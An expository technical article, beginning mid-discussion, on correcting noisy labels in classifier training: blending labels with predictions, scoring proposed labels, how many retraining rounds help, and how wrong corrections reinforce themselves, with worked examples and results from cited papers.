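Nguyen and colleagues repeat the mixing in every round, starting from the previous round's result:

```
label after round t = a * prediction + (1 - a) * label after round t-1
```

Here a is the weight on the prediction. If the prediction for the dog image stays the same, the given label's share shrinks to (1 − a)^t after t rounds. With a = 0.2, the label after one round is dog 0.88, fox 0.11 and cat 0.01, and "fox" becomes the most probable class only in round 10. With a = 0.8, the label after one round is dog 0.52, fox 0.44 and cat 0.04, and "fox" becomes the most probable class in round 2. If the retrained model stops predicting "fox" before then, the top class never switches. After the last round, the method takes the most probable class as the final label.

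The researchers compared this with outright replacement in each round, using labels from language models:

| Dataset | Wrong at the start | Wrong after outright replacement | Wrong after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 (satellite photographs, 45 classes) | 35.9% | 28.7% | 21.2% |
| AG News (news articles, 4 topics) | 19.0% | 17.2% | 16.3% |

Blending worked best with a large weight on the model's prediction, about 0.8 on RESISC45 and anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 on AG News. Weights this large change most labels quickly, so the benefit probably comes more from preserving the model's uncertainty than from changing labels gradually.

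Reducing the share of wrong labels sometimes made the classifier worse. On OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images, the method cut the share of wrong labels from 17.9% to 14.8%, but the F1 score of a classifier trained on the resulting data fell from 86.8 to 82.7.

### Keep, switch off or flip

Burgert, Henkel and Demir (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification*, use a rule with three outcomes. Their satellite images can each show several classes, so every image has a yes/no entry for each class. With p as the model's probability that the class is present, the rule is:

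```
entry says "present":
    p very low       -> flip to "absent"
    p fairly low     -> switch off
    otherwise        -> keep
entry says "absent":
    p very high      -> flip to "present"
    p fairly high    -> switch off
    otherwise        -> keep
```

Switching off an entry sets its weight in the classification loss to zero for that training step. The rule is applied to the entry again at later steps, so the decision is temporary. The image's other entries still count toward the loss.

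Most doubtful entries should be switched off rather than flipped, as an experiment with known errors shows. The researchers corrupted the labels of UCMerced, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs, at a noise rate of 40% and compared ways of handling the wrong entries. They measured the results by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the model ranks images that contain a class above those that do not. When the errors were missing classes, the score was 84.0 with the errors left in place and 90.8 with them switched off. When the errors were classes wrongly marked as present, the scores were 86.4 and 92.0. Flipping every wrong entry gave only slightly higher scores, and switching off achieved about 80% of the possible improvement.

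The researchers also applied each treatment to an equal number of correct entries that the model was likely to mistake for errors. Switching these off lowered the score moderately, while flipping them lowered it much more, especially when the noise consisted of missing classes.

Flipping a doubted label is easier with yes/no entries because each has only one alternative. The case for dropping a doubted label should therefore be at least as strong with many classes as with yes/no entries. But dropping loses more when an image has a single label, because the image is then left with none.

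The best thresholds changed with the noise rate and the type of error, and the researchers set them by hand. With artificial noise, the method beat the next best one by up to 8 points. On BigEarthNet, a large satellite dataset with natural errors, it scored 69.1, against 68.6 for the next best method and 67.5 for ordinary training.

### The flaw in using a single weight

In the mixing formula, the proposed label's weight is 1 − w, so lowering the weight on the current label raises the weight on the proposal by the same amount. But both labels can be unreliable, since the image may be hard, its true class may not be among the options, or the model may have learned the same mistake that is in the current label. A larger weight on the proposal improves the mixture only if the proposal is more likely to be right than the current label, which is also the condition for a round of flips to be useful.

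Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, examined this problem on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by crowd workers, in which 40% of the labels are wrong. Their method gave the current label a low score for 10,466 of the 50,000 images, and 9,993 of those labels (95%) were wrong. But the proposed label was right for only 58% of the 10,466 images. A formula that gave the proposed label more weight when the current label scored low would therefore have put heavy weight on thousands of wrong proposals.

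Among images whose current labels looked clean, with a score of at least 0.65 out of 1, the proposed label was right for 74.7% and confidently wrong for 19.2%. Where the given label was wrong, the proposal repeated it 99.7% of the time. The model had learned many of the errors so well that its proposals could not correct them. These figures are not direct evidence of harm from the single weight, because the formula gives the proposal little weight in this group.

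Fan and Li found a similar pattern in 800 Clothing1M images, using labels from the language model GPT-5.6 as the reference. Among labels that looked clean, the proposals matched the reference for 80% and were confidently wrong for 15%. This evidence is weaker because the reference labels may be wrong.

They trace the problem to the later layers of the network, which produce the predictions. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, they made three measurements:

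- **Training updates.** They compared each layer's average gradient under wrong and right labels for the same images. As noise rose from 20% to 80%, the difference relative to the right-label gradient grew from 1.57 to 2.05 in the first of four groups of layers, and from 1.83 to 3.83 in the last.
- **Position of mislabelled images.** They tested whether the features of a mislabelled image were closer to the average for its given class than to the average for its true class. At 50% noise, this was so for 29.0% of mislabelled images in the first group of layers and 99.7% in the last. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 28.3% and 98.9%.
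- **Usefulness of the features.** They fitted a simple linear classifier to the features of each group. Its average accuracy fell from 72.4% at 20% noise to 60.0% at 80%.

Most other networks showed the same drift towards the given classes. The main exception was MobileNetV2, a compact network, where only 20.9% of mislabelled images had moved closer to the wrong class in the last group at 50% noise on CIFAR-10.

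### Separate scores for the two labels

Fan and Li's remedy, TRACE, scores the current label and the proposed label separately. The score for the current label starts from the clean probability and adds a measure of whether the image keeps the same close neighbours from layer to layer, on the grounds that wrong labels disturb the early layers less. If two networks predict different classes, the score falls. The score for the proposed label is the highest probability in the proposal. The method then computes:

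```
A = score of current label
B = (1 - A) * score of proposed label

new label        = (A * current + B * proposed) / (A + B)
training weight  = A + B   (but at least 0.2)
```

If the current label of the dog image scores 0.09 and the proposal scores 0.55, A is 0.09 and B is 0.91 × 0.55 = 0.50. The new label is dog 0.49, fox 0.47 and cat 0.04, and the image has a training weight of 0.59. Under the single-weight formula, fox had the largest share and the image had full weight. Using two scores lowers an example's training weight when neither label is trustworthy.

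Fan and Li added TRACE to several existing methods without changing anything else in them. The average gains in test accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 1.2 points, and the largest was for Robust LR, which mixes labels with the predictions of two networks. In an experiment that isolated the effect of scoring the proposal, this step raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise from 76.58% to 76.89%. The whole method raised it from 75.68% to 76.95%, so much of the benefit came from judging the current label better.

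TRACE improved the proposals far more for random noise than for human errors. Among the wrong labels that the method doubted, the proposals' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 84.7% on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, but only from 59.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100N. This is probably because a proposal's score is just the model's confidence, which stays high for mistakes the model has learned. Fan and Li say that the score filters out uncertain proposals but does not guarantee that the rest are correct.

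### The pseudo-loss

Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2023), in *Is your noise correction noisy?*, had already scored the proposal itself. They first use the ordinary loss to find doubtful labels, then discard those labels and propose new ones. To make a proposal, they average the model's predictions for two slightly altered copies of the image, square the probabilities and divide by the largest. The pseudo-loss compares the proposal with the prediction for the unaltered image:

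```
pseudo-loss = - sum over classes c of proposed(c) * ln p(c)
```

If the average and the unaltered prediction for the dog image are both dog 0.40, fox 0.55 and cat 0.05, the proposal is dog 0.53, fox 1 and cat 0.01, and the pseudo-loss is 1.1. If both are dog 0.02, fox 0.97 and cat 0.01, the pseudo-loss is 0.03. A second mixture model, fitted to the pseudo-losses, converts each one into a probability that the proposal is right. That probability becomes the example's weight in training.

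| Training on 40% noise | CIFAR-100, artificial noise | miniImageNet, wrong images from the web |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3% | 46.4% |
| Doubted labels replaced by proposals | 74.5% | 55.1% |
| Proposals also weighted by pseudo-loss | 75.6% | 55.7% |

As with TRACE, scoring the proposed labels added much less than correcting the labels did. On data where 40% of the images belonged to none of the classes, scoring added more, 2.1 points, in a version that also trained the network to give images of the same class similar features. No proposed label can be right for images outside every class, so it makes sense to reduce their weight.

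The pseudo-loss was about as good as plain confidence at recognising correct proposals. Its practical advantage is that the mixture model adapts as the network grows more confident, so it needs no fixed threshold. But it has the same weakness that limits TRACE on human errors. Albert and colleagues found that wrong proposals became harder to detect late in training, as confirmation bias increased.

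## Retraining, and how many rounds help

After relabelling, many of the next model's training labels are the previous model's predictions, which add no new information to the data. The new model can still be more accurate, because each prediction draws on the labels of many similar examples.

### Averaging the labels of similar examples

Suppose 100 photographs of trucks look so alike that the model can't tell them apart until it starts to memorise. Sixty have the right label, and the 40 wrong labels are scattered over the nine other classes, four or five in each. As in the earlier truck example, the model's probabilities settle at the shares of the labels in the group, so it gives "truck" a probability of 0.60 and every other class about 0.04. Replacing all 100 labels with the most probable class corrects all 40 errors.

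In another group of 100 similar trucks, 60 have the label "automobile" and 40 have the correct label. The model gives "automobile" a probability of 0.60, and the same replacement makes the 40 correct labels wrong.

| Group of 100 | Right before | Model's top class | Repairs | Breaks | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 60 | truck | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| One shared error | 40 | automobile | 0 | 40 | 0 |

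All the labels in both groups now match the model's predictions, so another round would change none of them. Labels can therefore stop changing without being correct.

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out how this averaging develops over several rounds. They trained only the last layer of a network, on top of fixed features. Each new model learned from the full list of probabilities that the previous model produced, and only the first model saw the given labels. The analysis assumes that images of the same true class have more similar features than images of different classes, and it approximates the network's output function by a straight line. Counting the first model as t = 1, the output for a training image is then:

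```
output = a^t         * (the image's given label)
       + (b^t - a^t) * (average of the given labels in its true class)
       + (1 - b^t)   * (equal probability for every class)
```

The constants a and b lie between 0 and 1, and b is larger. Their values depend on the number of images, the penalty on large weights and how much more alike images of the same class are than images of different classes. Because a^t shrinks faster than b^t, the image's own label loses influence relative to the class average. After many rounds both become negligible, and the model gives every class nearly the same probability.

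The t-th model classifies every image correctly if this condition holds in each class:

```
share of right labels > share of any one wrong label + 1 / ((b/a)^t - 1)
```

The last term is a safety margin that shrinks with each round. In Jeong and Chung's illustration, with ten classes of 100 images, b/a is 1.34. The margin is 2.92 for the first model and 1.25, 0.70, 0.44 and 0.30 for the next four. If every class had labels like the group with scattered errors, the right label would lead each wrong one by 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, which first exceeds the margin at the fourth model. In the group with one shared error, the right label trails by 0.20, so no number of rounds is enough, and extra rounds do harm. The 40 correctly labelled images keep "truck" as their top class up to the sixth model, but switch to "automobile" from the seventh on.

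With 80% symmetric noise, the right label leads by only 0.11, and the formula gives eight models. By the eighth, the equal-probability term makes up 96% of the output, and on a mislabelled image the right class leads by only about 0.02 percentage points. A small imperfection in training could reverse that lead.

Jeong and Chung therefore also tried a shortcut: they retrained once, labelling each image with the first model's two most probable classes, weighted one half each. For a mislabelled image, these tend to be the memorised wrong label and the true one. Among images of the same true class, the true label then appears on nearly every image, while the wrong labels vary. In their analysis, this works whenever the true label is the most common one in its class, however small its lead.

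They tested both methods on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise:

| Test accuracy at a noise rate of | 70% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 51.2% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| One retraining | 52.9% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| Two retrainings | 52.7% | 44.9% | 38.2% |
| Three retrainings | 52.7% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| One retraining on the top two classes | 52.0% | 47.5% | 42.2% |

Nearly all the benefit of repeated retraining came from the first retraining. Keeping two candidates helped much more at the highest noise rates and slightly less at 70%.

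### A proof that retraining can help

The relabelling loop usually stores a single class as the new label instead of a list of probabilities. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that retraining on such labels can improve a model's accuracy. They studied the simplest version, which replaces all the labels with the model's predictions and retrains once.

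The data have two classes, +1 and −1, and each input is a vector of d numbers. A gap separates the classes along one direction, and the inputs vary at random in the others. Each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The classifier multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. For a new input, it predicts the sign of the inner product with that average, so each prediction is a vote of the noisy training labels, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one.

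Let n be the number of examples and g the distance from the class boundary to the nearest possible point. If the random variation has size 1 in every other direction, the main terms of the two error bounds are roughly:

```
before retraining:  error is at least  exp( -160 * (1-2p)^2 * g^4 * n/d )
after retraining:   error is at most   (n/2) * exp( -(1/8) * (1-2p) * g^4 * n/d )
```

The quantity 1 − 2p is the lead of right labels over wrong ones. It enters the first bound squared and the second unsquared. At p = 0.45 the lead is 0.1 and its square 0.01, so noise weakens the first model much more than the retrained one. For large n and d, the theorem states that retraining improves accuracy if, for some constant c,

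```
1/2 - c < p < 1/2
L * log(L)  <=  n  <=  d * L       where L = d / (g^4 * (1-2p)^2)
```

with the limits on n holding up to constant factors. The noise must be random and close to one half, and there must be enough data. Wider separation between the classes reduces the number of examples needed, while raising p from 0.40 to 0.45 roughly quadruples it. The lower limit on n comes from the precondition that Haase-Schütz and colleagues also set, that the model must be more accurate than its training labels. Any classifier needs on the order of d/(1 − 2p)² examples to achieve that. Das and colleagues think that the upper limit may come from their method of proof.

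The theorem explains why retraining can help, but it doesn't give the noise rate at which retraining starts to help. With the constants in the two bounds, it guarantees an improvement only when p is within about 0.0004 of one half. In a simulation with 300 examples and 50 dimensions, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7% even at p = 0.40 when g² was 0.5, but accuracy stayed at 68% when g² was 0.3.

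### Retraining on all predictions or only on those that agree

Das and colleagues then tested retraining on real data, with random errors added to the labels to protect privacy. This technique, called label differential privacy, prevents anyone from inferring a person's true label with confidence. The researchers trained an image network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used 5,000 correctly labelled images to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. They compared retraining on the predicted labels for all the images with consensus-based retraining, which used only the images whose predicted label matched the given one.

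| Dataset | Given labels right | Predicted labels right | Share of images in agreement | Agreeing labels right | Test accuracy, first model | Retrained on all | Retrained on agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 59.3% | 31% | 76.2% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 81.6% | 55% | 92.7% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 89.3% | 76% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
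| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 11% | 76.1% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 50.9% | 34% | 91.6% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 66.5% | 56% | 94.8% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

Training on only the agreeing labels gave the best result in every row, even when it meant discarding 89% of the images. Agreement is strong evidence that a label is right, because two independent mistakes rarely land on the same one of 99 wrong classes. In the noisiest CIFAR-100 run, if errors had been fully independent and evenly spread, the labels would have agreed on about 6% of the images, and about 90% of those labels would have been right. In fact they agreed on 11%, and 76% of those were right, probably because the model had learned some of the wrong labels it trained on.

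In the last row, the predicted labels were less accurate than the given ones (66.5% against 68.1%), so replacing every label introduced about 700 more errors than it corrected. By the bookkeeping rule for a useful round, this made the dataset worse, yet test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.0%. One possible reason is that a network can fit random errors only by memorising them, whereas a model's own errors follow patterns that a similar network learns easily, so they disturb its training less. The experiment did not test this explanation.

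The reverse happened in the first row, where relabelling raised label accuracy by 27 points but the model retrained on those labels gained only 2.3 points, because the first model had already averaged out most of the label noise. Whether to measure test accuracy or label accuracy therefore depends on whether the goal is a better classifier or a clean dataset.

The advantage of consensus-based retraining also held for a larger image network, for networks trained with noise-resistant methods and for news articles. One run on news articles improved from 69.2% to 75.6% after retraining on all predictions, and to 81.0% after retraining on only the agreeing ones. Retraining on the agreeing predictions also beat retraining on the examples on which the model was most confident. The main experiments used artificial noise and a single retraining, but a smaller test with human labelling errors also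 showed a benefit.

### Using the given label in every round

Consensus-based retraining discards every example on which the model and the given label disagree, and retraining on all predictions ignores the given label. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best way to combine the two in each round for two classes with random noise. The answer is again Bayes' rule, here written in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1:

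```
log-odds of +1 = prior log-odds + model's log-odds + (given label) * ln((1-p)/p)
new target     = 2 * P(+1) - 1
```

The prior term is zero when the classes are equally common. Suppose the model's log-odds for +1 are 2, a probability of 0.88, but the given label is −1. With 40% noise, the given label lowers the log-odds by 0.41. The probability of +1 becomes 0.83, and the next model trains on a target of 0.66. With 10% noise, the label lowers the log-odds by 2.20, and the target is −0.10, close to neutral. Retraining on all predictions would use +1 in both cases, and consensus-based retraining would drop the example.

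The formula uses the given label and its original noise rate in every round, so a loop that overwrites its labels should keep a copy of the originals. The model's evidence about an example must also not depend on that example's own label, or the label counts twice. Javanmard and colleagues subtract a correction term to remove this dependence, which in their setting has the same effect as drawing new inputs in each round. Held-out predictions serve a similar purpose in the ordinary loop. A practical version of the method, for training the last layer of a pretrained network, beat simpler ways of retraining at high noise rates.

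### Why later rounds can make the model worse

Retraining on predictions can also shrink the part of the prediction that comes from the true value, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the true value is 1 and the label is 1 plus random noise. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the penalty can make the model predict half the label. A second model trained on that prediction with the same penalty predicts a quarter of the label. This reduces the noise to a quarter of its original size, but it also reduces the true value's contribution from 1 to a quarter.

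| Variance of the label noise | Error of first model | Error after retraining on its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 | 0.56 + 0.25 = 0.81 |

In each sum, the first number comes from shrinking the true value and the second from the noise. Retraining helps only with the noisier label. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, proved the general result for ridge regression, that the best weight on the predictions increases with the label noise. This weight can exceed 1. With a noise variance of 4 in the example, the best target is 1.2 times the prediction minus 0.2 times the label, which lowers the error to 0.80. In their classification experiments, weights above 1 worked better on several datasets with 30% or 50% wrong labels. Without label errors, training on the predictions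 alone brought no gain.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, calculated how this trade-off develops over many rounds for linear regression with more features than examples. In round 0, they fit a model to noisy labels. In each later round, they draw new inputs, label them with the previous model's predictions and fit a new model to the newly labelled data.

With fewer examples than features, each new model can recover only the part of its predecessor that the new inputs happen to cover. The noise in the first fit is spread over all directions, so every round removes a large share of it. The signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary strongly, so each round removes only a little. The total error is the sum of a part that grows as the signal fades and a part that shrinks as the noise disappears:

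```
lost signal:      B(t) = S * s * (1 - k^(t+1))^2                where k = s/(s + τ)
remaining noise:  V(t) = V(t-1)/(1 + τ) + (τ*S/s) * k^(2t+2)
                  V(0) = N/τ + τ*S*s/(s + τ)^2
total error:      B(t) + V(t)
```

Here S is the strength of the signal (r² in the paper's notation), N is the variance of the label noise (σ²), and s is the variance of the inputs along the signal's direction, compared with 1 in every other direction. The number of features divided by the number of examples is 1 + τ. With s = 25, τ = 1 and S = N = 1, there are twice as many features as examples. The errors are:

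| Round | Lost signal | Remaining noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.119 | 0.911 |

Two rounds of retraining are best here, and by round 4 the model has lost most of the improvement. If the rounds continued indefinitely, the error would rise to 25, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. With ten times as much label noise, the best number of rounds rises from 2 to 5.

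Retraining weakens weak patterns fastest. At τ = 1, each fit keeps 96% of the signal in a direction with s = 25 and 67% in one with s = 2. After the three fits of rounds 0 to 2, 89% of the strong pattern remains and 30% of the weak one. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no intermediate round is best. The error moves steadily towards the error of always predicting zero, so more rounds help only if the first model did worse than that.

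Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure with a deep network on CIFAR-10. They trained the first model on 10,000 images with symmetric label noise and used a fresh set in each round. At 40% noise, test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two retrainings and then rose to 45.0%. At 80% noise, it fell in all four rounds. This matches the theory's prediction that noisier labels justify more rounds, but a rise of 1.4 points at one noise rate is modest evidence for a general rule.

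Unlike this procedure, the relabelling loop reuses the same inputs, selects which labels to change and keeps many given labels. Wu and colleagues never return to the given labels after round 0, and they say that reused data and filtered predictions still need analysis. In classification, storing only the top class also undoes some of the shrinkage, because a prediction of 0.6 becomes a label of 1. The best round in the table is therefore not a recommendation for the loop.

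### Estimating the best round without clean labels

The same paper proposes a way to find the lowest point of the error curve using only the original noisy examples. The error on those examples is misleadingly low, because the first model trained on their labels and its successors inherit part of that influence. The criterion, iterated generalised cross-validation, corrects for this:

```
corrected error(i) = (label_i - prediction_i in round t)
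                   + M(t) * (label_i - prediction_i in round 0)

M(t) = influence in round t / (1 - influence in round 0)
score for round t  = average of the squared corrected errors
```

Influence here means how much a prediction changes, on average, when the example's own label changes by 1. Suppose it falls from 0.5 in round 0 to 0.2 in round t, so M is 0.4. If an example's label is 1.0 and the predictions are 0.8 in round 0 and 0.5 in round t, the errors are 0.2 and 0.5, and the corrected error is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58. This estimates the error the model would have made if it had never seen this label.

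Wu and colleagues proved that, as the dataset grows, the score approaches the true error plus the variance of the label noise. This variance is the same in every round, so the round with the lowest score has the lowest true error. The score can also be used to choose the strength of the penalty. Its formula relies on each model being a linear function of the previous one, so it does not carry over directly to relabelling and retraining with a neural network.

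### Keeping the given labels in the mix

Later rounds need not do harm if training keeps using the given labels. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, studied retraining on the same inputs with a mixture of given labels and predictions. In ridge regression, the best weight on the predictions can be calculated from the errors of two models, one trained on the given labels and one trained only on the predictions. Suppose both have a mean squared error of 1.0, the average product of their errors is 0.9, and the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.2. The best weight is then (1.0 − 0.9)/0.2 = 0.5, and a model trained on the mixture has an error of 1.0 − 0.1²/0.2 = 0.95. It does better than either of the two models because their mistakes partly cancel out.

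A weight of zero reproduces the original model, so the best weight can never give a worse one. Dang and colleagues also proved that the error never rises from one round to the next if every round uses its own best weight. The best weight is positive if a stronger penalty would have improved the first model, because training on the predictions shrinks the model further, and negative if the penalty was already too strong.

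The guarantee holds only for the best weight, which a practitioner has to estimate. Dang and colleagues developed an estimate that uses only the training data and needs no refitting for each candidate weight. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) also analyses retraining that returns to the original data at each stage, and finds that the best tuning parameters differ between stages. Using the same ones in every round is therefore unlikely to be the best choice.

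### How quickly the gains level off

Retraining can also stop helping without making the model worse. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analysed a classifier that starts from a few labelled examples and labels a new batch of unlabelled ones in each round. In one setting, with 400 features, two overlapping classes, 20 labelled examples and 400 new examples per round, their formula gives an accuracy of 65% at the start, then 72%, 79%, 83% and 84%. Accuracy levels off at about 85%, below the 91% that the best possible classifier would reach, because each batch is too small to remove the remaining error. They also proved that rejecting low-confidence predictions can help, which supports using a confidence threshold in the loop.

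Whether more rounds help can depend on how much the classes overlap. He, Yan and Tan (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked the gap between test loss and training loss in a similar procedure that kept the labelled examples in every round. When the classes overlapped little, the gap shrank in the early rounds and then levelled off. When they overlapped a lot, it grew with each round, though a penalty on large weights slowed the growth. Experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR showed the same pattern. A smaller gap means less overfitting but does not guarantee higher accuracy.

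Accuracy also levelled off early in a recent experiment with a much larger model. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026), an image-and-text model generated its own training labels for wildlife photographs from four locations. Average accuracy was 70.06% after one round, 70.59% after two and 70.65% after three, then stayed between 70.50% and 70.60%. Only the gain from one round to two was statistically significant. The share of high-confidence outputs also rose between the first and second rounds and barely changed from the third round on.

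## How a wrong correction reinforces itself

A wrong correction becomes harder to find once the next model has trained on it. Take a photograph of a red-coated dog that carries the correct label, "dog":

1. The model gives the photograph the probabilities fox 0.95, dog 0.04 and cat 0.01. The loss on "dog" is 3.2, so the selection rule doubts the label.
2. The loop replaces "dog" with "fox". Under the same model, the new label has a loss of only 0.05.
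3. A fresh model trains on "fox". Its weights carry nothing over from the first model, but the label does, so it learns the same mistake.
4. In the next round the loss is low and the prediction matches the label, so the selection rule treats the label as clean. The two-curve mixture model from the earlier example puts the clean probability of "dog" near zero in step 1 and that of "fox" above 99.9% now.
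5. The photograph is now one more red-coated animal labelled "fox". The model raises the probability of "fox" for similar dogs, and the loop flips those that cross the threshold.

Nobody looked at the photograph again between steps 1 and 4. The label "fox" seems reliable only because the model that proposed it and the model that checks it make the same mistake.

Wrong labels that the loop never changed also reinforce themselves. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *SemiNLL* that an example wrongly judged clean in one round tends to be judged clean again in the next, because the model has overfitted to its label.

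### Round two of the invented dataset

After round one, 1,300 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and 500 of those came from the model.

Suppose the second model disagrees with 900 labels and the loop flips 600 of them. It repairs 200, breaks 350 and exchanges one wrong label for another in 50 cases. The net loss is 150 correct labels, and label accuracy falls from 87% to 85.5%. Suppose also that none of the 250 wrong labels it flipped were among the 500 from round one, since the second model has learned those:

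| | Before the loop | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,000 | 8,700 | 8,550 |
| Wrong since the start | 2,000 | 800 | 550 |
| Wrong because of a flip | 0 | 500 | 900 |

More than 60% of the remaining errors come from the model. Round two did worse than round one because the easy-to-find errors were already gone. On the 600 flipped examples, the proposed label was right 33% of the time and the current label 58%.

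Meanwhile, agreement between the second model and the labels rose from 91% to 97%. Every flip turns a disagreement into a match, whether the new label is right or wrong, so agreement has to rise. The number of flips also fell, from 1,500 to 600. Someone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the loop was converging on clean labels.

### Growing confidence in wrong predictions

In psychology, confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect predictions, and gives "noise accumulation" as another name for this. It credits the term to earlier work, including Tarvainen and Valpola's 2017 paper on averaging a model's weights over training.

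They studied the effect in semi-supervised learning, where only a few images have labels. On CIFAR-10 they kept 500 or 4,000 labels and trained a network on those images for ten epochs. The network then labelled all the other images, trained on the full set, and replaced its own labels with its latest predictions after every epoch. This amounts to a relabelling loop with hundreds of very short rounds and no confidence threshold.

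The average of −ln p over all ten classes, where p is the probability the network gives a class, measures how certain the network is. It is 2.3 if every class has the same probability, and 4.2 if one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. In the plain version of the loop, the average for wrongly classified images rose sharply during training, which means the network became more certain of its mistakes.

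They then tried putting at least 16 images with genuine labels in every batch of 100. They also tried mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions.

| Validation error | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 genuine labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
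| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

Both changes also lowered the certainty of wrong predictions. With only 500 labels, a batch of 100 contains one genuine label on average, so the network trains almost entirely on its own output.

Compared with training only on the labelled images, the plain loop helped when the first model was fairly accurate and seems to have made things worse when it was not. Networks trained only on those images had test errors of 19.3% with 4,000 labels and 43.6% with 500. The comparison is rough because those networks used stronger data augmentation and were tested on different images.

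The error also depended on the network. With 500 labels and both changes in place, it was 29.5% for one architecture, against 13.7% and 13.9% for two others. Arazo and colleagues attribute the higher error to the network fitting the wrong predictions without properly learning the labelled images.

Every example enters the relabelling loop with a given label, which can counteract the model's mistakes. This protection weakens each time the loop overwrites a given label.

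### Failed corrections in DivideMix

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found confirmation bias in DivideMix, a method designed for noisy labels. DivideMix drops suspect labels and trains on its own predictions for those images. They studied it on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise. In their version of this noise, a random class replaces the label on 90% of the images. The random class is sometimes the true one, so 81% of the labels were wrong.

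In every epoch they sorted the training images into four groups:

| Group | Prediction and given label | Prediction and true label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label confirmed | same | same |
| Wrong label corrected | different | same |
| Wrong label repeated | same | different |
| Failed correction | different | different |

The group of repeated errors stayed small, so DivideMix mostly avoided memorising the wrong labels it was given. But failed corrections made up a large part of the dataset throughout training, and they served as training targets in later epochs. The failed corrections also include images whose given label was right but whose prediction was wrong, and a relabelling loop would break those labels. DivideMix's final test accuracy was about 75%. If it did about as well on the training images, about a quarter of its predictions were wrong, and most of those were failed corrections.

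Chen and colleagues also object to dropping suspect labels, since even a wrong label can be informative. For example, an aeroplane labelled "bird" looks somewhat like a bird.

### What Robust LR changed

Their own method, Robust LR, keeps every given label. It applies the single-weight mixing formula, with the clean probability as the weight, to all images, including those whose labels DivideMix would drop. Three features work against confirmation bias:

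- The method trains two networks. Each network's clean probabilities come from the other's losses, and the proposed label is the average of both predictions.
- The networks score and label lightly altered images but train on heavily altered ones, with changed colours, distorted shapes and blanked-out squares. This makes it harder to memorise a wrong label.
- Each round starts again from the given labels. A wrong correction therefore doesn't become the next round's current label, and it returns only if the networks propose it again.

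With 90% noise on CIFAR-10, Robust LR reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix, and had a much smaller group of failed corrections. Most of that gain may come from the heavy alterations, since AugDesc, which uses the same alterations, reached 89.6%. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with an estimated 8% of labels wrong, Robust LR reached 88.5%, compared with 84.1% for the best earlier method.

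Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time and recorded the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 during training and the average over the last ten epochs:

| Version | 20% noise, best | 20% noise, last | 90% noise, best | 90% noise, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.5% | 96.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Given or proposed label, never a mixture | 96.3% | 96.2% | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 87.6% | 31.1% |
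| One network | 96.4% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Light alterations only | 92.6% | 92.5% | 48.7% | 24.3% |

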